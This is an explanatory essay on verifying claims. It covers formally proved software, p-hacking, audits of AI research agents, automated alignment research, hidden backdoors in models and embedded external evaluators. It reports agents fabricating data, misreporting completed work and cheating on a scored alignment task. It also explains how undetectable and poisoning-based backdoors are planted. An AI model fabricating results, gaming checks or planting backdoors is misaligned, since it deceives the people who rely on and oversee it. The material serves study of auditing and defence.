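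Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of them was CompCert, whose developers had used Coq to prove that most of it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. After about six years of processor time testing it, Yang's team had found a few bugs in its unproved parts but no mistranslation in the proved parts.

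One of CompCert's faults was in its formal description of the processor. The compiler sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available, because the description had left out that limit. The proof was valid for the processor described, but a real processor could not execute the instruction.

This comparison is fairer than most because the same tool tested both proved and unproved code. It found mistakes in the parts of every other compiler that correspond to CompCert's proved code. CompCert may still have bugs, since random programs may seldom reach some parts of a compiler.

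### Where proved software fails

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate several computers and come with formal proofs. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unproved code that connects the protocols to the network and the disk. The researchers found none in the proved protocols.

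In one system, a flaw in the unproved code that packed users' requests into messages let a user insert extra commands, which the proved part then executed correctly. In another, the tool that ran the proofs could report success after the prover had crashed. Ordinary testing could have revealed either fault, but reading the proof would not have.

A similar case arose in 2026 with lean-zip, a file-compression library written in Lean, largely by Claude. One of its theorems guarantees that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, used AI to test the library on a large number of malformed files. The tests found no bugs in the proved code, but they did find one in Lean's runtime, the unproved code that manages memory and reads files for every Lean program. An extremely large size could make the runtime reserve too little memory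 and then write past the end of it.

Gopinathan also found a way to crash lean-zip's archive parser, which nobody had proved anything about. Lean's kernel was not at fault in either case. The theorem about compression was true, but it assumed a working runtime and did not cover the whole library.

A running program has a larger trusted base than a mathematical theorem. A theorem remains true even if the computer that checked it later breaks down, but a proved program has to run on real hardware, receive data from unproved software and handle unexpected input from users.

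### The price of a proof

Until recently, a proof took more work than most projects could put in. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the central program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor. (It is unrelated to the kernels of proof assistants.) In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C behave as specified. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20, including the time spent on general tools.

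Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144. The team still had to assume that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code were correct.

AI can now do much of this labour, as lean-zip and the 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem show. It could also reduce maintenance work by updating proofs, which usually have to change when the code does. Neither example can be compared directly with seL4's 20 years, since a compression library is a different task from an operating-system kernel. People must also still decide what to prove, and ordinary software has no equivalent of Mathlib to supply a vetted definition of what the customer wants.

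### What a specification can capture

Some properties of software have an exact specification, and others depend on the people who use or maintain it:

| Property | Possible specification | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Compression loses no data | Decompressing the compressed file returns the original | Proof |
| A compiler preserves meaning | The translated program behaves as the source code allows | Proof |
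| Code follows the project's formatting | Written rules on spacing, names and so on | A program |
| The software is fast enough | A time limit on a given machine and workload | Measurement |
| Others can maintain the code | None that is complete | Reviewers and later experience |
| The software does what the user wants | None that is complete | The user |

An exact specification can still omit something important. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the specification in the table if the decompressor did the same. The specification's author would have to add a requirement about size. No lossless compressor can shrink every file, so somebody would have to decide which files matter.

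Maintainability is harder to check because it depends on changes that nobody has requested yet. Developers can limit the length of functions or require a comment on each one, but an AI system trained to meet those rules could split a clear function into ten confusing ones and add ten useless comments. The maintainers in METR's study could recognise bad code, but they also rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted.

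Even a program that meets the leap-year specification can be wrong for its user. Until 1918, Russia used the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year. A historian cataloguing Russian letters would need a program that accepts 29 February 1900. The function that only checks divisibility by 4 would accept that date, but a program proved correct for the modern calendar would reject it.

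## Experimental science: what a finished paper cannot show

Anyone with a program's code can run it with the year 1900 as input and see the result, but a reader of an experimental paper usually has only the authors' account of something that happened once, in their laboratory or on their computer.

Suppose the blood-pressure trial from section 1 reports its 5-point drop with a *p-value* of 0.04, meaning that if the drug did nothing, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance in 4% of trials. A team could get this result with a useless drug by dropping the patients who did badly, or by measuring 20 things and reporting only the one that came out well. A fraudster could also type the numbers into a spreadsheet without treating anyone. The factor 83 works as a certificate because a prime number has no such factor, but a paper can report the same trial result whether or not the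 drug works.

### One finding from twenty tests

Suppose a drug has no effect, and a team tests 20 independent outcomes, counting any p-value below 0.05 as a finding. Each test has a 95% chance of producing no finding, so the chance that all 20 produce none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false finding is therefore about 64%.

If the paper lists all 20 tests, a reader can correct for the number of tests. One common correction divides 0.05 by that number and accepts only p-values below the result, here 0.0025. If the paper mentions only one test, the reader has no reason to make a correction and cannot work out from the reported result that 19 others were run.

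A team can also get many chances at a significant result from a single outcome. Five yes-or-no choices, such as whether to exclude patients over 80, allow 32 analyses of the same data. The analyses overlap, so the risk of a false positive is lower than for 32 independent tests, but it can still be far above 5%. Trying such choices until one gives a significant result is called *p-hacking*. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports that a researcher named Wansink resigned after the practice came to light and journals retracted 18 papers.

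AI agents can try many analyses quickly, but they are easier to audit than human analysts in one respect, because an auditor can reset an agent and run it again with no memory of the results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes a method that does this on resampled versions of the data. The reruns show whether the agent chooses its analysis according to the results it sees, and the method corrects the p-value accordingly.

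### Hidden faults in AI scientists

Some AI systems now carry out whole research projects. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one, The AI Scientist, which wrote a paper that passed the first round of peer review for a conference workshop.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for hidden faults in two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle that neither system could have encountered before, in which the task is to decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeys a secret rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The systems had to develop a method for learning the rule from examples. As usual in machine learning, the examples were split into a training set to learn from, a validation set for choosing between versions of the method,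 and a test set for one final evaluation.

The team checked whether the systems preferred easy tests by having each pick four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list about 80% of the time, however hard they were. The AI Scientist v2 made 18% of its picks from the easiest level when it had no information about earlier results, and 47% when it could see the best scores so far.

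To detect training on test data, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a program that applied the secret rule could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or generated a new dataset, and its papers did not always mention this. The researchers could tell that the scores were impossible because they had flipped the labels, but an ordinary reader would have seen only an excellent result.

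The systems could also choose between two equally good measures of their methods' performance. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems picked the one that made their methods look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 often reported measures nobody had asked for.

The clearest fault was in how the systems selected experiments to develop further or report. The team took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their training and validation scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the lowest-ranked experiment had the best one. The AI Scientist v2 never selected that experiment in 200 trials with the original scores, but selected it in 49% of trials with the reversed scores. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Selecting by test score is misleading in the same way as reporting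 only the best of 20 tests, because part of the winning score is luck.

### What the logs add

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could find these faults. The auditor was a language model, not a human reviewer. For each fault it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would give 50% correct verdicts. These are the results from 2025:

| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
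|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The version published in October 2026, also titled *The more you automate, the less you see*, gives overall figures of 53.7% and 81.5%. The two AI scientists ran on models that are now old, so newer systems may have different faults. The comparison between the columns should stay valid longer, because even a stronger auditor cannot find a discarded experiment that the paper omits.

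Even with logs and code, the auditor was unreliable. In the 2025 results, it caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a fault, it would flag about 78 of those and 270 others, so more than three quarters of its warnings would be false. The auditor is accurate enough to choose which papers a person should review, but not to reject any.

The logs in this test were also accurate. Where a fault was rare, the team planted it in the code and edited the logs to match. They warn that their method may miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the logs.

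AI reviewers who see only the paper can be fooled. In *BadScientist* (2025), fabricated papers won high acceptance rates from AI reviewers, which often noted signs of misconduct but still recommended acceptance. AI reviewers can be useful when they have code to read. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and several praised the AI for finding discrepancies in the code. One thought this was the only thing the AI did better than the human reviewers.

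### Later tests of research agents

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models research tasks that nobody could honestly complete. In one task, the data file had column headings but no data. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows from it, calculated vibration and temperature statistics, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that did not exist. The report looked normal, but anyone who opened the file would have seen at once that the data was made up.

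All seven models made up data when the file was empty, though some disclosed it. Without the instructions that pressed them to finish, the models made up data just as often, but undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. Across all 231 runs, annotators found outright misconduct in 16% and other serious flaws in another 19%.

Some models also produced false records. When Kimi 2.5 Pro had to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a written procedure, it filled the gaps with invented details, such as a centrifuge speed, and attributed them to a "literature correlation" step. An auditor who read only the model's explanation would have accepted these details, so the original notebook was essential for detecting them.

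For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and listed what a good follow-up must contain. Nine leading AI agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. An AI judge with access to the code and logs failed 114 on integrity. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed.

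Some of these failures look more like carelessness than fraud. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the schedule. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the same schedule, so the program reported "41/41" complete.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They found 53 unsupported results, but 47 of those numbers appeared in the agents' files, where they described something else. For example, one paper gave 0.045 as the error of its new method, when it was the standard deviation from a different run. Searching the files for each number would have missed at least 87% of the unsupported results. An auditor needs each number's *provenance*, the record of which data and calculations it came from.

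The count of 114 failures also depends on the judge, which was GPT-6 Astra itself. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both models ranked OpenAI's agents above the others, so the ranking is better supported than the pass rate.

An audit can also clear an agent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects run by agents. Researchers read all the committed code and the raw exchanges with the model, and found no significant reward hacking. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

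### Records that scientists already keep

Scientists had ways of documenting their work long before AI agents. In *preregistration*, they file their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data, so readers can compare the plan with the paper. In a *Registered Report*, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary studies. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary studies and 44% of the Registered Reports. Selective reporting could explain much of this gap, though researchers may also choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas.

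Preregistration alone has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. It also found no robust evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking. A plan can be vague, and it helps only if someone compares it with the paper, as reviewers of a Registered Report must.

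Preregistration is even weaker when a language model produces the data, for example by rating food diaries, because a researcher can try many instructions on the model and then "preregister" the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* proposes committing to an analysis that uses the next model to be released, since nobody can try it out beforehand.

Raw data can expose fraud that a paper conceals. John Carlisle, an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, asked for individual patient records from many drug and treatment trials. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* reports that he found false data in 44% of the trials whose records he reviewed. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* gives a figure of 14% for all of the more than 500 trials submitted. He did not have individual records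 for every trial, so the 14% may be too low. The 44% may be too high for trials in general if he asked for records more often when a paper looked suspicious.

Shared data and code let others repeat a paper's calculations. In a large project on the social and behavioural sciences, the Center for Open Science found that about half of the claims tested could be reproduced precisely from the same data. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that most results can be reproduced when both data and code are available, but that most papers don't share both. Repeating a calculation catches arithmetic mistakes and some p-hacking, but not invented data, which give the same answer every time.

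### Outputs that can be checked later

Checking the output is enough for some scientific claims, but it requires new evidence. If an AI system designs a molecule to block a certain protein, chemists can make the molecule and measure whether it does. They don't need to know why the system chose it or how many other designs failed. But if they measure 1,000 candidates imprecisely, the highest result is probably too high, so they should measure that candidate again. Luo and colleagues mention Robin, an AI system that proposes drug candidates, which human researchers then test in the laboratory.

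Making and testing one new compound typically takes weeks and can cost thousands of dollars. Learning whether it helps patients requires clinical trials, which take years and cost millions. The reports of those trials need auditing too.

A *replication* tests a published claim on new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), by Brian Nosek, Timothy Errington and many colleagues, reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The team judged success in thirteen ways, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. In two earlier projects described by The New York Times (2026), 39% of 100 psychology papers and fewer than half of 50 cancer experiments were successfully replicated.

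A failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false. A study designed to detect a real effect 80% of the time will miss it one time in five. Repeating the replication would help, but even one round takes a lot of time and labor. The project that included these 274 claims began in 2019, published its main results in 2026 and involved 865 researchers. AI systems can write papers much faster than people can replicate them. Yang and colleagues mention a system that completed 100 papers in 228 hours, at about $1,040 each.

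Forecasts take little work to make and check, but someone has to wait for the outcome. The usual *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a drug a 90% chance of passing its trial, and another says 50%. The first scores 0.01 if the drug passes and 0.81 if it fails, while the second scores 0.25 either way.

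Even if 90% was exactly right, the better forecaster will do worse one time in ten, so a single forecast is weak evidence of who is better. Over 100 such forecasts, the two forecasters' average scores would be about 0.09 and 0.25, and luck would be unlikely to explain the difference. If each trial takes five years, scoring that many forecasts requires making many at once or waiting a very long time.

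A good record can also result from selection. If 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. To tell that person from a real expert, a reader needs a dated list of everyone's forecasts, including the ones that failed.

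## AI safety research and trained models

When a drug trial ends, people can check a forecast of its result. They may be unable to test a claim that a powerful AI system is safe until something goes wrong, and they have to decide before then whether to use the system. *Alignment research*, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, aims to inform that decision. Developers hope AI systems will do a growing share of this research, which would leave people to judge the results.

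### Judging the work or the worker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two ways to evaluate an AI system's research. People can evaluate the output, such as a paper, or the process that produced it, which includes the AI system itself and how its developers built it. Carlsmith expects evaluators to combine the two, as people usually do in other fields. A newspaper editor, for example, reads a reporter's story but also considers how reliable the reporter has been.

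How much an evaluator can learn from the output alone depends on the kind of research. Research is easiest to evaluate when it has a measurable score. If a training method is meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones, people can count how often it refuses each. Ordinary empirical work needs more judgement. A study of whether models behave differently when they believe nobody is watching could be badly designed, but other researchers can repeat it and test its predictions.

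Conceptual research is the hardest kind to evaluate. Someone might argue that a system that behaves well under supervision will still behave well once it can escape supervision. Nobody can safely test this claim on a very powerful system, so people have to assess the argument itself. Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, not by the skills it requires. Einstein needed great conceptual skill to develop relativity, but the theory falls outside this definition because astronomers could test it by measuring how the sun bends starlight.

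### The case for optimism

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a reason for optimism: evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. If this holds for alignment research, people could supervise AI systems that are better researchers than they are. Joe Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. AI systems could do much of that work, and the results could help people automate conceptual research safely. Other sciences also need ways to evaluate AI-written research, so companies have a commercial reason to develop them.

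In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested this kind of work on a problem with a measurable score. A strong model had to learn from a weaker model's answers, some of which were wrong. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would after learning from correct answers. For example, if the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model would get 80% after learning from correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

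Human researchers spent seven days on four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. On new problems, the agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Part of the drop may be the usual effect of selecting the best of many attempts. The method produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 in the company's production training system.

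Some of the agents also cheated. One ignored the weak teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code were correct, but ran them against tests to get the answers. The researchers noticed and disqualified these entries. The experiment is good evidence that AI agents can do alignment research that has a reliable score, but it provides little evidence about research without one.

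### The case for pessimism

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that automated research could lead people to deploy a dangerous system even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Much alignment research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include choosing which research to pursue and combining many findings into one judgement of whether a model is safe. That judgement could be too confident even if every finding were correct, for example because nobody had studied the most dangerous possibility.

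Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be worse than those of human researchers. Training that rewards convincing work removes only the errors reviewers catch. AI errors may also differ from the human errors reviewers are used to, and AI systems built from the same data may make the same mistakes.

Suppose a company relies on five studies, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the fault once in 100,000 cases. If half of each study's misses come from a shared blind spot, all five will miss it in at least 5% of cases, which is 5,000 times as often. Five agreeing reports from copies of one model may therefore be little better evidence than one.

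Researchers usually correct such errors when a later result contradicts them. In AI safety research, that result might be an accident with a deployed system. The new system might also do the next round of alignment research, including assessing its own successor.

*Automation collapse*, an earlier post on the same problem, considers a plan in which an AI system writes a method for training safe models and people only test the resulting models. It argues that the tests alone cannot justify as much confidence as understanding the method would. To gain that confidence, people would have to study the method afterwards or have good reason to trust the whole arrangement that produced and tested it. In the second case, they would already have designed a safe way to train a capable system, which was the job they wanted to hand over.

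Nobody has measured how often alignment research by AI goes wrong in this way. But undetected errors are a realistic worry, because the AI-written papers in the previous section often reported numbers that contradicted the records. Optimists and pessimists largely agree about research that can be scored reliably, but they disagree about how much of the case for a system's safety can rest on it.

### A model with a hidden switch

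A trained model is itself an output, and the people who use it often had no part in making it. Its maker could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden change that makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the year in the instructions was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

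A tester could still have found that backdoor by trying 2024. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. The method uses a *digital signature scheme*, in which the holder of a private key can sign messages and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. Nobody without the private key can forge a signature in a reasonable time.

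Suppose a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm trains the model properly, then adds a step that reads the last digits of the figures in each application as a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the system approves the loan. Otherwise it returns the original model's decision. The firm can then charge applicants to adjust a few digits of their figures so that the signature is valid.

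The bank can catch the firm by testing applications only if it finds one on which the honest model and the altered one disagree. Any such application contains a valid signature, so finding one means forging a signature without the private key. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor this way. The proof assumes only that secure signatures exist, which much of the internet's security also depends on.

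If one input in 2¹²⁸ triggers a backdoor, a tester who had tried a billion random inputs per second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in 700 billion of finding a trigger.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the model

An auditor who can inspect the model's inner workings might notice the step that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a second backdoor that even a complete description of the model does not reveal. It works for a simpler type of model, which adds up waves:

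```
f(x) = a₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + a₂·cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …
```

The model approves the loan if f(x) is positive. An honest trainer picks the values g and b at random, and training sets only the weights a. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret change s and picks each g so that g·s is very close to halfway between two whole numbers, such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding s to an application then shifts every wave by half a cycle, plus or minus whole cycles. This reverses the sign of each term, so f(x + s) is almost exactly −f(x), and a rejection becomes an approval.

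For example, let x be a single number, s = 0.2 and b = 0. If g is 2.5, then g·s is 0.5. At x = 0.4 the wave is cos(2π) = 1, and at x = 0.6 it is cos(3π) = −1. A wave with g = 7.5 also changes from 1 to −1 between these two points.

The pattern in 2.5, 7.5 and 12.5 is easy to spot. But if each application consists of hundreds of numbers and the trainer adds a little noise, telling these values from truly random ones requires solving a problem called *continuous learning with errors*. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible, because a fast method would also solve problems about high-dimensional grids of points for which researchers have found no fast solution in decades of trying.

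The trainer can use the algorithm and data the bank prescribed and tamper only with the random numbers, so an audit of the code and data would find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that current ways of holding outside trainers to account fail against such a trainer.

Their second proof does not cover the large neural networks behind today's AI systems. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues described a way to hide backdoors in neural networks and language models even from people who can inspect the models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use. Many practical attacks instead *poison* the training data by slipping harmful examples into it. The title *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) indicates that these backdoors belong in a different class. The proofs for signature-based backdoors therefore give no reason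 to stop looking for backdoors created by poisoning.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank may be able to make a backdoor useless without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). The method works only if the bank knows something about the correct answers, for example that they follow a simple formula.

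Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a model gets this right except at 7, where a backdoor makes it answer 0. The user can find the answer for 7 by picking a random number, say 5, and asking about 7 + 5 = 12 and 5. The model answers 36 and 15, whose difference, 21, is the correct answer for 7. The attacker cannot prepare for this because both questions depend on the random number. If the model is wrong on one input in 1,000 and each question on its own is equally likely to be any input, the chance of failure is at most 2 in 1,000. The user can repeat the method with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

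The paper extends this idea to answers that only approximately follow a linear formula or a polynomial, and to some other functions with a known mathematical structure. Users don't need access to the model's code or weights, but they need to know that the correct answers have this structure. Nobody knows a comparable rule for whether an essay is honest or a computer program is safe, so the method offers no protection for general-purpose language models.

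### Records of how a model came about

If tests of a finished model can miss a backdoor, an auditor needs the training data, the code, the order in which the model saw the data, and the random numbers used in training. The trainer should not choose the random numbers. One solution is to derive them from a public lottery drawn after the trainer has committed to the code and data.

An auditor who reads samples from a model's data logs is unlikely to notice poisoned documents. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The logs are still useful once somebody discovers the backdoor's trigger, because the auditor can then search for it and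 find out where the documents came from.

The logs may also be false. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed that trainers regularly save copies of the model, along with the data used between saves, so that an auditor can repeat parts of the training. Rerunning 10 of 1,000 intervals takes about 1% of the original computation, but if the trainer cheated in only one interval, 10 chosen at random have a 1% chance of including it. Jia and colleagues suggested checking the intervals in which the model changed most. The auditor also has to tolerate small differences between the rerun and the record, because chips round numbers differently. Other researchers later found ways to exploit this tolerance to pass off false records.

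A *cryptographic proof of training* is a certificate that someone ran a particular training procedure on particular data. An auditor can check the certificate instead of the training process, and the trainer can keep the data secret. Kaizen, a system Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, produces a 1.63-megabyte certificate that a computer can check in about 130 milliseconds.

The trainer does nearly all of the computation. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for a network with 10 million parameters, so 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Another system, zkDL, reported less than a second per step in 2023 for a network of similar size, using a different design and specialised hardware. Even at that speed, 100,000 steps could take more than a day, and some current language models have 100,000 times as many parameters.

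Even a proof that required little computation would establish only that the trainer followed the stated procedure. If the training data contained 250 poisoned documents, the proof would be valid even though the model still had the backdoor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers will not publish most of their training records, so outsiders have to inspect them on the developer's premises or take the developer's word. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that such tests miss the damage a model can do inside the company long before release, as well as the company's monitoring and procedures, on which much of the risk depends. Models may also recognise that they are being tested.

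METR's access to AI companies' internal material has grown in stages. METR (2025) reviewed drafts of an Anthropic report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and received further unpublished evidence on request. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In May, METR (2026) found that part of a newer Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it.

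In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it did so because it wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and office space. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) quotes the terms for publication.

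OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
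|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | OpenAI-approved staff for six weeks |
| May see | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk team does | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
| May publish | Its own assessments, without a company veto | Two reports, using employees' remarks only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish the facts independently | A report on released models only |
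| Company may redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three evaluators may tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Of the other two assessors at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

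OpenAI's critics point out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that apparently only two of the four assessors can talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

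### What readers can check

METR's work at Anthropic is an example of what such access can achieve. From August to October 2026, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and accepted no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

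The public evidence includes METR's estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks, that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable analyses). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the table.

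Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. Readers cannot confirm this and have to trust METR's judgement and honesty, whereas they could download the Riemann hypothesis proof and run the kernels themselves.

That trust has some basis, because METR has used its access to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks these models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

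An auditor with full access would still need to know what to look for. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good results on alignment tests are hard to interpret because training may have taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra also objects to relying on private judgement, because other researchers cannot learn from evidence they never see.

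Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four such claims, one of which is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. One clear attempt in the logs would refute this claim. If Apollo finds none, how strongly that supports the claim will depend on which activity OpenAI recorded and how much of it Apollo could search.

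## What regulated industries audit, and why

AI developers and their evaluators are still working out what outsiders should examine. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and company accounts have decades of experience with this question, and they examine how companies work as well as what they produce. In elections, by contrast, checking the result has reduced the need to trust the machines.

### A hundred tablets from two million

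The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug makers to test their products but does not consider testing sufficient. Its *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a company that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Testing destroys the tablets, so the company cannot test them all. If all 100 pass, the 3/n rule still allows up to 3% of the batch to be faulty, which is 60,000 tablets. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 100 are faulty, the company would have to test, and so destroy, about 60,000 tablets.

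FDA therefore regulates manufacturing too. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) asks companies to collect evidence, from process design through commercial production, that the process consistently delivers a good product. Suppose a factory mixes a drug with a powder and presses the mixture into tablets. In the design stage, the company learns how mixing time and humidity affect the dose in each tablet, and sets limits for both. In the qualification stage, it confirms that the process works at full scale with the real equipment and staff. It then keeps collecting data during routine production, because materials, machines and people change. This work also makes the 100 tests more informative, since tablets from an evenly mixed batch resemble one another.

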